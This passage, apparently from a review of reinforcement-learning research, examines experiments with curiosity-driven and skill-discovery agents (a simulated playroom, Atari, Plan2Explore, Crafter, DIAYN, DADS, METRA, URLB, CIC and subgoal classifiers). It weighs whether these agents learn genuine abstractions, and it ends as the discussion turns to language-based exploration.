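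## Experiments with curious agents in richer simulated worlds

In a small world, an experimenter can check every variable, but a curious agent soon runs out of things to explore. Since 2018, researchers have also trained agents without task rewards in rooms with simulated physics, in video games and on robot arms with blocks. Most of what can happen in these worlds is dull, so the intrinsic reward has to lead the agent to the interesting events. Many of the agents did striking things, but it is harder to establish what they learned from doing them.

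### A playroom with a model of the model's errors

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put an agent in a simulated 10-by-10-metre room with one or two objects. The agent is a sphere with a camera. It can roll forwards or backwards, turn, and apply a force and a twist to any object in view and within 2 metres. The objects are all blue and equally heavy, and come in 16 shapes (spheres, cubes, cones and cylinders in various proportions). The agent receives no words, task or score. A shorter companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), adds that the agent's visual network starts from random weights, without training on labelled photographs.

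Two networks learn side by side, and a simple rule turns their output into actions:

1. The world model receives the images from before and after an action and guesses the action. For each component, such as forward speed or upward force, it chooses between negative, close to zero and positive.
2. The self-model receives the two latest images and a proposed action, and predicts how large the world model's error will be at each of the next T steps.
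3. The policy draws 1,000 random actions, adds up the predicted errors for each, and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(β × total predicted error).

If three actions had predicted totals of 1, 2 and 3, and β were 1, the agent would pick them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. "Self-aware" in the paper's title means only that the second network predicts the errors of the first.

The agent's behaviour changed in stages. At first it mostly moved about, and the world model's error fell as the network learned how the agent's own motion changes its view. The error then rose, which was a sign of progress, because the policy had found the object and inferring a push from its effects is much harder than inferring a turn. With two objects in the room, there was a third stage in which the agent brought both within reach and played with them together. This stage appeared when the self-model predicted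 40 steps ahead, but not with 5 steps, or with 20 in the companion paper.

Haber and colleagues also trained control agents that acted at random, had a world model whose encoder used frozen random weights, or both. They then fitted linear probes to the networks' layers, using 16,000 labelled images, to test whether the probes could read off the object's position and shape. Random guessing would identify 6% of the shapes.

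| Encoder and policy | Frames with an object in reach | Own forward motion guessed correctly, no object in reach | Force on object guessed correctly | Error in locating object, pixels | Shapes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 0.5% | 65.9% | 20.8% | 15.0 | 13.0% |
| Frozen, curious | 47.9% | 56.0% | 33.1% | 10.1 | 22.0% |
| Learned, random | 0.4% | 96.0% | 42.1% | 5.9 | 12.3% |
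| Learned, curious | 61.1% | 95.3% | 51.1% | 4.4 | 28.5% |

With a learned encoder, switching from random to curious actions more than doubled the share of shapes that a probe could identify, from 12.3% to 28.5%. With two objects in the room during training, the same switch raised it from 16.1% to 39.7%. Under random actions, training the encoder did not improve shape recognition (12.3%, against 13.0% with frozen weights), presumably because the agent had an object in reach in only one frame out of 250. The improvement therefore came from the data that curious play produced, and this is the best evidence in this group of studies that an intrinsic reward can improve a representation.

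A frozen encoder can't learn shapes, so the information behind its 22.0% probably came from the self-model, which was still learning. The probes could use any layer of either network.

The curious agent had an object in reach about 150 times as often as the random one, so its advantage may come from seeing more objects up close. The experiment didn't include a scripted agent that rolled up to the object and pushed it at random, which would have shown whether the choice of pushes mattered.

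### What the playroom's designers supplied

Telling a cone from a cylinder at different distances and angles requires a modest degree of abstraction, because the network has to discard position and pose. But people chose the 16 categories and supplied the labels for the probe. Even the best agent's probe was wrong most of the time.

The action space is a bigger concern because it already divides the world into separate objects. In the room with one object, six of the eight action components are forces and twists that act directly on the object. With two objects, each has its own six. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn to use an arm or discover that the world contains separate things it can push.

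The training labels also gave the world model indirect information about whether an object was in reach. In the companion paper, Haber and colleagues set the labels for force and twist to zero whenever no object was.

The self-model also benefited from the researchers' tuning. It predicted only whether the error would exceed certain thresholds, not its exact size. For the one-object room, Haber and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.28, which their supplement describes as "tuned for object attention". It lay below nearly all the errors from playing with an object and above nearly all those from the agent's own motion, so predicting a large error was nearly the same as predicting that an object was in reach. They add that the threshold seems to matter only because it separates these two cases, but the agent was supposed to find that distinction itself.

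Some of the errors that attracted the agent may also have been impossible to reduce. If the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays put no matter how hard the agent pushes, so no network could recover the force from the images. This is a form of the noisy-television problem. Haber and colleagues tried a variant that predicts future features instead, partly to avoid this problem. That agent had an object in reach in only 12.8% of frames, and its probe identified 18.7% of shapes. The researchers say it is unclear whether the variant fully solved the problem.

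The force scores also need a baseline. The boundaries between the three answers lie at −0.1 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the test forces were spread evenly over that scale, always answering "positive" would be right 45% of the time. The curious agent's 51.1% is only slightly better, and its 43.2% for twists is slightly worse.

### Games played on curiosity alone

Video games avoid some of these problems because the agent gets only the screen and the ordinary controls. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate them.

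They also hid the end of each game from the agent, because this signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will achieve a high score. Without the signal, dying was like any other event to the curious agents, but they still tended to avoid it because it sent them back to a beginning they could already predict.

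With inverse-dynamics features, the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator broke down.

High scores don't show that curiosity had produced good features, though. An agent whose prediction errors were computed on features from a frozen random network beat random play in 70% of the games, nearly as often as the agent using inverse-dynamics features. The inverse-dynamics agent outscored the random-features agent in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48, and if the two were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance about a third of the time. The policy's own network did learn, but the study compared only scores,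 not what that network represented.

Burda and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. Game designers arrange their worlds so that players see new things as they make progress, so an agent that seeks novelty will make progress without any reward from the game. In Breakout, every broken brick leaves a more complicated pattern, while running out of lives restores the familiar wall. In Mario, both the new scenery and the goal lie to the right. Where novelty doesn't lead toward the designer's goal, curiosity can do worse than random play, as it did in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

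The objection is weaker for some of the other environments. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the agent could move in any direction and no designer had laid out a route, but something like walking still emerged. For Bengio's test, the objection means that the layout of the world counts as something people supplied, along with words and rewards.

### Exploring first, learning the task later

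Another way to evaluate an agent is to test it on tasks it wasn't given while exploring. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* with Plan2Explore, an agent that controls simulated bodies from 64-by-64-pixel images.

Plan2Explore's intrinsic reward is disagreement among five small predictors. Ordinary curiosity rewards a surprise only after it has happened, but Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on futures simulated by its world model, so the agent can head for places where the predictors are likely to disagree. After exploration, the experimenters provide a reward function for a task, such as running. The agent uses it to score the experience it has already recorded, then trains a new policy entirely inside the world model. The first column of figures below shows scores out of 1,000 without any further experience, and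 the second shows scores after brief practice on the task.

| Reward while exploring | No practice, average of 20 tasks | 150,000 steps of practice, average of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| None (random actions) | 342 | 155 |
| The task itself, throughout | 695 | 700 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the running task for a two-legged "cheetah", Plan2Explore scored 784 and random exploration 0.8, because random actions never make the body run. But random exploration did better on four of the 20 tasks. On the harder of two tasks in which a finger turns an object to a target, random exploration scored 464 and Plan2Explore 271. Curiosity evidently helps mainly where random actions seldom reach the situations that matter for the task.

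A comparison by Sekar and colleagues supports Bengio's case for removing task rewards. They trained an agent to run forwards with the cheetah's body, then used its world model to learn to run backwards and flip in either direction. The agent did about as badly as one that had explored at random, whereas Plan2Explore did well on all these tasks. Training on a single task had evidently limited the agent's experience to what running forwards required.

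None of this requires abstractions. A model that tracks the angle and speed of every joint could support the same scores on all four cheetah tasks without any variable for "upright" or "about to tip over".

Plan2Explore did much worse in Crafter, which Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of the game Minecraft. The player has to find food and water, fight off monsters, and collect materials for better and better tools. Hafner counts 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and combines the success rates s_i, in percent, as follows:

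score = exp( average of ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

This scoring favours breadth. An agent that unlocks each achievement in 1% of its games scores 1.0, while one that collects wood in every game but unlocks nothing else scores 0.23.

| Agent | Task reward | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5 |
| DreamerV2, a world-model agent | Yes | 10.0 |
| Plan2Explore | No | 2.1 |
| Random network distillation | No | 2.0 |
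| Random actions | No | 1.6 |

All the artificial agents had a million steps. The two curious agents barely beat random actions, even though the game makes crafting easy. Each tool has its own action, so an agent with the right materials next to a table only has to choose that action. The list of achievements also reflects a human judgement about what is worth doing, so a curious agent would score nothing for studying how zombies move.

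*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares three agents in Crafter. Two have intrinsic rewards, one based on entropy and the other on information gain, and the third is trained on a reward tailored to the game. The third explored better by most measures. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) pre-trains agents on a single Crafter map and evaluates them on others, which tests whether learning carries over to new layouts, though the trees, tables and rules stay the same.

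### Behaviours that emerge and vanish

A score at the end of training can miss much of what a curious agent does. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained a simulated robot arm with two cubes on prediction error alone for 100,000 episodes and recorded how its behaviour changed. In the run they describe in detail, the arm

- soon pushed both cubes around, and used the sloping walls of the bin to help pick them up;
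- came to prefer the red cube after about 15,000 episodes, and could lift a cube reliably without the slopes after about 25,000;
- carried cubes over long distances, and out of the workspace, from about 40,000;
- balanced cubes on their edges and corners at around 70,000;
- began to move both cubes at once after about 80,000.

After a while, the agent replaced each behaviour with another, because the world model had learned to predict its results and other behaviours now earned more reward. A humanoid robot went through a similar sequence, from stumbling to balancing on one foot, sitting down and leaping backwards.

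To check whether the lost behaviours were useful, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the arm's policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five of the saved copies as fixed skills. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as hand-designed intermediate rewards for the task.

An experimenter who examined only the final agent would have missed these skills. But a behaviour can vanish while the knowledge behind it remains. The world model trained on a mixture of old and new recordings, so it might still have predicted the results of lifting after the arm stopped doing it. In Bengio's test, experimenters should therefore probe both networks several times during training.

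A cube balanced on its corner is about to fall, like Bengio's pile of blocks, but the arm need not have discovered instability to balance it. A tiny nudge can topple the cube in any direction, so its next position is very hard to predict, and a reward for prediction error will favour such situations even if no variable in the network stands for "unstable".

The designers had also given the agents a good deal of help. Instead of images, the arm received 72 numbers, 24 of them for each cube, including its size, its speed and its position relative to the gripper. The humanoid's episodes ended as soon as it leaned too far. Since the reward was always positive, staying upright earned more of it, so this rule helped the robot learn to balance early on. Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal to avoid such effects.

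### Lists of objects and a reward for order

Designers who give the agent a list of objects can also build that list into its world model. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) did this in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, with a method called CEE-US. Its world model is a graph neural network in which every object is a node and the same small network computes the effect of any object on any other, so whatever it learns about one pair of blocks applies to every pair. The intrinsic reward is again disagreement, here among the predictions of several such models, and the agent plans its actions to maximize it.

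Sancaktar and colleagues compared this design with ordinary networks that received the same numbers as one long list. In a flat world with four objects, the graph networks' disagreement was concentrated around the objects after 25 rounds of training, while the ordinary networks took more than 100 rounds to reach that point. The agents then had to push all the objects to one spot, a task they hadn't trained on.

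| World model | After 100 rounds | After 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of objects | 70% | 91% |
| Ordinary network | 8% | 90% |

The built-in structure made learning much faster, but the ordinary network caught up. Only the graph network could handle a different number of objects, and it succeeded 93% of the time with either three or five. This generalisation is useful, but it comes from the designers' decision to treat all objects alike, so the agent didn't have to discover it through curiosity.

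In a second world, a robot arm with blocks on a large table began to lift them after about 30 rounds, or 60,000 steps. Later it also threw and flipped them, but it had less success at building. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023) explains that rewards for uncertainty favour chaos, because a thrown block is much harder to predict than one resting on another. An agent that prefers chaos rarely builds anything that stands, so it may have few chances to learn the concept "about to fall".

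Their remedy is a second reward, for order. For each pair of blocks, the program notes how far apart they are along the x and y axes, rounded to a grid. The more often the same distances recur, the lower the entropy of the list and the higher the reward. Six blocks make 15 pairs, so the entropy is

- 3.9 bits if all the distances differ, as in a random scatter;
- 2.1 bits for an evenly spaced row;
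- 0 bits for a stack, since every pair is 0 apart on both axes.

After free play under different rewards, the robots had to solve tasks by planning with the world models they had learned.

| Reward during free play | Tower of 3 | Pyramid of 5 | Picking and placing | Throwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 40% | 14% | 90% | 49% |
| Order | 64% | 25% | 74% | 21% |
| Both | 75% | 49% | 90% | 32% |
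| None (planning with the true simulator) | 99% | 82% | 99% | 97% |

The reward for order helped with building but hurt throwing. An agent with only this reward sometimes made a neat row and then left it alone for the rest of the episode, since touching it could only lower the reward. Adding the disagreement reward gave the agent a reason to keep trying things.

The robot built towers without a reward for towers, but stacks scored highest because Sancaktar and colleagues had left height out of the calculation. With height included, a stack has the same 2.1 bits as a row on the table, and the robot has no special reason to build upwards. They acknowledge that using only x and y encodes the direction of gravity. They also say that the designer specifies the representation in which the reward measures order, and suggest learning one in which human structures such as towers and bridges count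 as regular.

### Behaviour, prediction and representation

The controls in the playroom experiment show that an agent can have one of interesting behaviour, better prediction and abstract representation without the others, although papers on curious agents often present the three as parts of one success. The curious agent with the frozen encoder behaved interestingly, with an object in reach in nearly half of all frames, but its world model predicted the agent's own motion less accurately than the world model of the agent with a frozen encoder and random actions. The agent with a learned encoder and random actions predicted its own motion correctly 96% of the time, but a probe could identify shapes no better from its networks than from frozen random ones.

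Behaviour is the weakest evidence of the three, because the reward can explain it directly. An agent rewarded for hard-to-predict events will play with objects if objects are hard to predict, even if it has no concept of an object. Better prediction is stronger evidence, especially when it helps the agent with new tasks, as it did for Plan2Explore, but a model can predict well without abstracting anything.

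In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train one encoder on the current situation and action, and another on later situations. Training pulls together the representations of a moment and a later moment in the same run, and pushes apart those of unrelated moments. The agent's reward is the distance between the representations of the present and an actual later situation, so it seeks situations from which the future is hard to predict. Television static doesn't help match a moment with its future, so the encoders can ignore it, and the agent explored equally well with and without it.

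This training favours information about the future, which is close to what Bengio wanted from an abstraction. But it may also bring back the problem of the wall that keeps its colour. If each run took place in a room of a different colour, the colour would help greatly in matching each present to its future, so the training would reward the encoders for representing it.

Mohamed and colleagues report that their agent covers more of its world than earlier agents in mazes, object manipulation and Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter. But coverage measures behaviour. The 2018 playroom experiment remains a more informative design for studying how curiosity affects a representation, because it combines a probe with controls for both the policy and the encoder.

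Burda and colleagues come closer to testing for abstraction in an experiment with Super Mario Bros. They trained agents on curiosity in the game's first level, then continued the training in two others, one with the same daytime colours and one with night-time colours. Agents that used inverse-dynamics features learned faster in both new levels than agents starting from scratch. Agents that used random features had an advantage only in the daytime level. This would be expected if the learned features had kept the shapes of enemies and obstacles and dropped the colours. But the night-time level was also harder in other ways, and a single pair of levels can't separate these explanations. A test that changed only the colours of the first level would separate them.

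Crafter could support a more direct test. The game keeps a record of what each cell contains, which the agent can't see but experimenters can use to check the agent's representation. They could fit a probe for a relation such as "this monster can reach me" and test it on new maps, with the same controls that Haber and colleagues used for shapes.

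## Experiments on learned skills and their reuse

A skill such as "walk east" is an abstraction if it works from many starting points and in many postures. Researchers usually test such skills by transfer, giving the agent a task it has not trained on and measuring how much the skills help.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

DIAYN (*Diversity is All You Need*) is the best-known method for learning skills without a task. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a network that predicts which skill the agent is using.

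1. The program draws a skill z at random from a fixed list.
2. The policy receives z along with each observation and follows that skill for the whole episode.
3. The discriminator looks at the current state s and gives each skill a probability q(z|s).
4. The policy earns a reward for making the right guess likely, while the discriminator trains to guess better.

The reward is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

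where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, the agent earns log(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.28 if the discriminator is 90% sure of the right one, and 0 if the discriminator can only guess. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. The discriminator sees states and not actions, so a robot arm can't earn anything by pressing harder on a cup that doesn't move.

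On a small grid with two skills and no bonus for randomness, the best solution is to give each skill half of the cells. Simulated robots learned skills that included running, hopping, flipping and falling over. Some skills could do a standard task, such as getting a car out of a valley, even though the agent had never been rewarded for it.

The researchers reused the skills in two ways. They took the skill that scored best on a task and continued training it with the task reward, which took less time than training from random weights. They also froze all the skills and trained a controller to choose among them. Using such a controller, a simulated cheetah learned to jump hurdles and a four-legged ant learned to visit five points in order.

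People still helped the agents in two ways. The first was to restrict what the discriminator saw. The ant did better when the discriminator saw only its centre of mass, so that location mattered and leg positions didn't. The second was to end an episode when the agent fell. In *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested DIAYN on a one-legged hopper in two simulators. In the first, which the original DIAYN experiments had used, an episode ends when the hopper loses its balance. DIAYN did fairly well there, but an agent that received 1 point per time step did better. In the second, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and both agents scored close to zero, so the hopper had evidently learned to balance in the first because falling ended the episode.

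### Predictable skills and distant destinations

A skill can be recognisable and still be hard to use, if its result varies too much from one attempt to the next. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, changed the objective to favour predictable skills. Their method, DADS, replaces the discriminator with a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill:

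r = log [ q(s′|s,z) / average of q(s′|s,z_i) over randomly drawn skills z_i ]

If the model assigns the actual next state a density of 0.8 under the current skill and an average of 0.2 under other skills, the agent receives a reward of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. A flip earns little reward because its landing is hard to predict, and the simulated cheetah mostly learned to run.

The model also lets the agent plan. Given a goal, the agent simulates several sequences of skills, starts the best one, and plans again after a few steps. If it holds each skill for ten steps, it can plan 40 steps ahead with four choices. Sharma and colleagues sent the ant to goals it had not trained on. On average, the ant got closer than a standard world-model agent that had trained on the same goal.

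*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS) also trained a controller to choose among frozen skills. The controller could steer the ant with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, although the DIAYN paper had reported success on a different navigation task. Training for both sets of skills used only the ant's x and y coordinates, so the comparison is good evidence that predictability makes skills reusable. That restriction also means that people had chosen what the skills should be about. A follow-up, *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reduced the amount of data DADS needs and tested it on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

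In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) raise a more basic objection to mutual information, that it doesn't measure how different two skills are. Suppose the agent stands with a knee bent by 10 degrees in one skill and by 20 degrees in another. A good discriminator can tell the two apart perfectly, so the agent can get the full reward without going anywhere, as much as it would get for running in opposite directions.

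METRA therefore measures difference in time. It uses the reward that Contrastive Successor Features later adopted, r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, but trains the encoder φ under a constraint:

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

Two postures that are one step apart can then differ by at most 1 in the learned features, while two places 100 steps apart can differ by up to 100. An encoder with only two features will do best by representing the robot's position on the floor and ignoring the pose of its legs, without a designer having to specify the x and y coordinates as features.

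In tests by Park and colleagues, METRA was the only method that learned to move a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid around from camera images alone. Controllers that used its frozen skills performed best or nearly best on all five later tasks. The agent could also head for a goal g without more training by choosing the skill that points from φ(s) to φ(g). The researchers used no rule that ended episodes early, but they coloured the floor so the agent could see where it was, and they chose the number of skill dimensions for each robot.

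METRA would probably not discover that a tower is about to fall. The distance it learns between two states can't exceed the number of steps needed to get from one to the other in the quicker direction. If a tower takes five steps to collapse and 200 to rebuild, the standing and fallen towers can be at most 5 apart, so an encoder with few features gains little by representing the difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too restrictive where actions are hard to undo, and suggest using an asymmetric distance.

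### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

These methods were hard to compare because each paper had its own tasks and training code. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent first spends 2 million steps in a simulated body without task rewards. It then gets a task and 100,000 steps to adapt. There are twelve tasks in all:

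- a two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run or flip;
- a quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump;
- a robot arm has to reach one of four targets.

The researchers ran eight methods with the same learning algorithm, so that only the intrinsic rewards and the parts needed to compute them differed. The best reached 40–70% of the performance of an agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps. When agents received the body's coordinates directly, an agent starting from random weights was competitive with most of the pretrained ones. Most methods lost between 20% and 50% of their performance when they had to learn from images. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer pretraining brought no improvement or made the results worse. Skill-learning methods, including DIAYN, did worse as a group than methods that rewarded prediction error or varied data.

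Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) reversed that last result. It trains an encoder to match each pair of successive states with the skill that produced it, and rewards the agent for transitions that lie far from earlier ones in the encoder's features. With coordinate inputs, it scored 79% higher than the best earlier skill-learning method and 18% higher than the best earlier method of any kind. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

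Laskin, Liu and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator's score to CIC's reward for variety, to reward recognisable skills as DIAYN does, but this lowered the average score on eight tasks from about 0.8 to 0.62. The skills still mattered through the encoder's loss. When the researchers removed that loss in a small test with three runs, the agent's behaviour collapsed. The reward and the loss thus served separate purposes, as they would in Bengio's experiment.

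By 2022, the benchmark was nearly solved for agents that learn from images. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) reported this result after combining intrinsic rewards with a world model.

| Agent | Pretrained without task reward | World model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.2% |
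| Disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore with selective reuse | Yes | Yes | 83.1% |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 93.6% |

In "selective reuse", the agent keeps only the parts likely to help. It always keeps the world model and discards the critic, the network that estimates future reward, because the critic was trained on a reward other than the task's. It keeps the policy for the walker and quadruped but not for the arm, where a tendency to move far from the start could make the agent miss its target. The full method adds a planner and a different intrinsic reward.

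Researchers still used the benchmark in 2025. *AMPED* (2025) follows the benchmark's two stages and its division of methods into three families. *SEMDICE* (2025) trains a policy to visit all states as evenly as possible. With coordinate inputs, it adapted better than the benchmark's methods based on prediction error or varied data, but worse than CIC (2022).

In 2026, some of the work moved to other tests. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) compares a new method with CIC and random network distillation in small grid worlds, one of which consists of two 7-by-7 rooms joined by a corridor. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that discovered skills often don't match the tasks people set, which limits their use without further training. It favors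 methods that learn features from which an agent can work out a good policy once it knows the reward, although earlier methods of this kind did poorly with images.

### Does faster adaptation show an abstraction?

It is tempting to conclude that an agent that adapts quickly must have learned the right abstractions. But there are simpler explanations.

One possible explanation for fast adaptation is that the agent has seen more of its world. A world model trained on varied data will make better predictions during adaptation, whether or not it has learned any abstractions. Rajeswar and colleagues also pretrained world models on random actions, and for the robot arm this worked better than pretraining with rewards for prediction error or varied data. Fast adaptation is therefore weak evidence for what an intrinsic reward has taught the agent. *SEMDICE* also supports this conclusion, since it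 adapts well with no skills and no separate loss for learning features.

Pretraining may also help by leaving the network at a good starting point. A walker that can already balance needs only small changes to its weights to learn to walk. In the DIAYN experiments, the reward that the best skill had trained on was already close to the true task reward, so continuing to train that skill was much like resuming half-finished training on the task.

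Some of the gain can also come from search. The CIC agent spends its first 4,000 steps trying different skill settings on the task before changing any weights, and its choice of setting makes a large difference. Having many varied behaviours helps this search even if each one is useful only in narrow circumstances.

The benchmark can't separate these explanations, because only the reward changes while the body and the physics stay the same. A "walk" skill that meets the definition of an abstraction should also work on a slope or with a heavier body. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* that generalisation in current methods is brittle and often fails under such changes. They propose a training loss that steers skills toward features of the agent's own body.

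Tests with frozen skills are better than fine-tuning because the skills have to work without further training, but most of these tests still take place in the environment where the agent learned them. A more informative experiment would train a new network on the curious agent's recordings, to measure the effect of the data alone, and then compare it with the original agent in a changed environment.

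### Subgoals that ignore most of the picture

Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that most skill-learning methods don't abstract enough. When an agent finds something interesting, these methods train it to return to the full state in which it found it. Suppose a robot picks up a cup from a table with five other objects, each in any of ten places. "Holding the cup" is then true in 100,000 arrangements, but a state-reaching skill aims for only one of them. The agent would need a separate skill for every arrangement, and each would be hard to learn because its target is so small.

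Their method looks for the few features that made the moment interesting:

1. The agent explores and keeps a novelty score for each image, which works like the visit-count bonus 1/√N.
2. If the highest score in a run is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the program compares that image with one or more dull ones from around the same time.
3. A vision program divides the novel image into patches, such as a key, a door or the player.
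4. The program works out which patches account for the jump in novelty.
5. It builds a classifier that checks only those patches and ignores everything else.
6. The agent trains a skill whose only reward is making the classifier fire. It can later use this skill to return to such a situation and explore from there.

In the simpler worlds, step 4 replaces one patch at a time with its counterpart from the dull image. The threshold for keeping a patch is a fall of 0.1 in the novelty score. For example, if the score is 0.9 and falls to 0.3 when the key is replaced, but only to 0.86 when the door is replaced, the classifier keeps the key and drops the door.

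This fails when either of two patches would be enough to make the image novel. In a new room with unfamiliar walls and an unfamiliar ladder, replacing one leaves the other, so the score hardly changes and the classifier would keep neither. For more complex images, the researchers therefore approximate Shapley values. These average a patch's contribution over every order in which the patches could be added, so the walls and the ladder would each get half the credit.

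The resulting classifiers come close to the statements about a few variables that the consciousness prior describes. One fires whenever the agent is in the locked room with the ball, wherever the key is and whether or not the door is open. Another checks that the player has a sword and is near two skulls. The method also helps steer attention away from trivial predictions. A wall that always has the same colour never causes a jump in novelty, so no classifier will single it out.

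Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in three worlds with images as input. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. In Visual Taxi, it has to pick up a passenger and drive to one of eight destinations. The third is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is known for its rare rewards. The researchers compared the method with a state-reaching agent called Pixel Equality and two agents without skills, one of which earned a novelty bonus on top of the task reward. The method got the best final score in all three worlds, over five runs each. Pixel Equality did better than the agent with the novelty bonus in KeyCorridor but worse in the other two worlds.

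The comparison was flawed because agents look for new subgoals only after reaching an old one, so an agent that often misses its targets also explores less. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge* in which both agents got the same fixed set of novel moments. Pixel Equality still scored 0, and the agent with abstract subgoals scored about 1,100.

This is good evidence that a subgoal should leave out some details, but Pixel Equality is a weak baseline. It requires almost every pixel to match, so a change in the score display or the number of lives could make a subgoal unreachable. It also used settings tuned for the method it was compared with. Other state-reaching methods accept images that are merely similar, but the study doesn't include one. The study also lacks a comparison with classifiers that check randomly chosen patches, which would show whether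 the patches need to be ones that explain the novelty.

In the tuning experiments, the agent did better with a lower threshold for keeping patches. Bagaria and colleagues say the lower threshold made the classifiers more general. This is puzzling because it also keeps more patches, which one would expect to make a classifier more specific.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the typical classifier fired in about 71 different states, and one recognised when the player was in the same part of the screen in several rooms. Others were too narrow to be much use, such as one for picking up a key with exactly one life left. Some depended on moving enemies that the agent can't control. Each classifier also starts from a single example, so nothing in the method teaches it to recognise keys of different shapes.

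The study's exploration policy maximises task reward as well as novelty, so it is not a pure version of Bengio's test. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, task reward also influences which skill the agent chooses. This matters less in KeyCorridor and Visual Taxi, where the only reward comes at the end and so could not have influenced any subgoal the agent found before its first success. The fixed set of moments in the second experiment also came from exploration driven by novelty alone.

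The patches are a bigger problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they come from the Segment Anything Model, a network that other researchers had trained to outline objects in images. In the two grid worlds, they come from a simple program that finds contours against an unchanging background. So the agent doesn't have to discover that the picture contains separate things, only which of them matter. Bagaria and colleagues suggest learning the features instead, and cite Action-Controllable Factorization, which Konidaris helped develop. With that change and the task reward set to zero, their method would come much closer to the experiment Bengio proposed.

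## Comparisons of agents with and without language

Most of the agents described so far trained without language, and many of them missed things that a person would notice immediately. Comparing them with agents that receive language gives an idea of what agents lose without it.

Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to expect agents without language to be at a large disadvantage. They write that human language "pre-packages abstraction", because it offers a ready-made way to divide the world into objects and relations and to recombine them. Someone who hears "cup" applied to a steel mug and a paper beaker learns from the word that the two belong together and that the material doesn't matter. An agent without language has to work this out from experience.

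But Shanahan and Mitchell also think that abstractions built on language arguably depend on an older ability, shared by animals without language, to abstract from sensing and moving. If so, removing language should make abstraction slower for an agent but not impossible.

### Exploration with and without descriptions

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong et al., 2022) adds a version that also uses language to each of two existing exploration methods. In one example, an agent starts in the kitchen of a large house and has to make an omelette. A simple novelty reward leads it to explore every room, although it should stay by the stove.

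The first method, NovelD, rewards the agent for stepping from a familiar situation into a less familiar one:

r_t = max[ nov(s_t) − α × nov(s_{t−1}), 0 ]

Here nov(s) is the novelty of situation s, which random network distillation estimates, and α is a weight. The agent earns this bonus only the first time it visits a situation in an episode. With α = 0.5, stepping from a corridor with novelty 0.2 into a room with novelty 0.6 earns 0.5, and stepping back earns nothing. The language version adds a second bonus with the same formula, computed on a description of the situation, such as "open the red door".

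The other method, AMIGo, trains a teacher network that sets goals for a student. In the original version, a goal is a square on the map. The student earns a reward of 1 for reaching it, and the teacher earns a reward if the student succeeds but takes more steps than a set threshold. Every time the student completes ten such goals in a row, the threshold rises by one step, so the goals get harder. In the language version, the teacher picks a description that the student has encountered before, and the student has to make it true.

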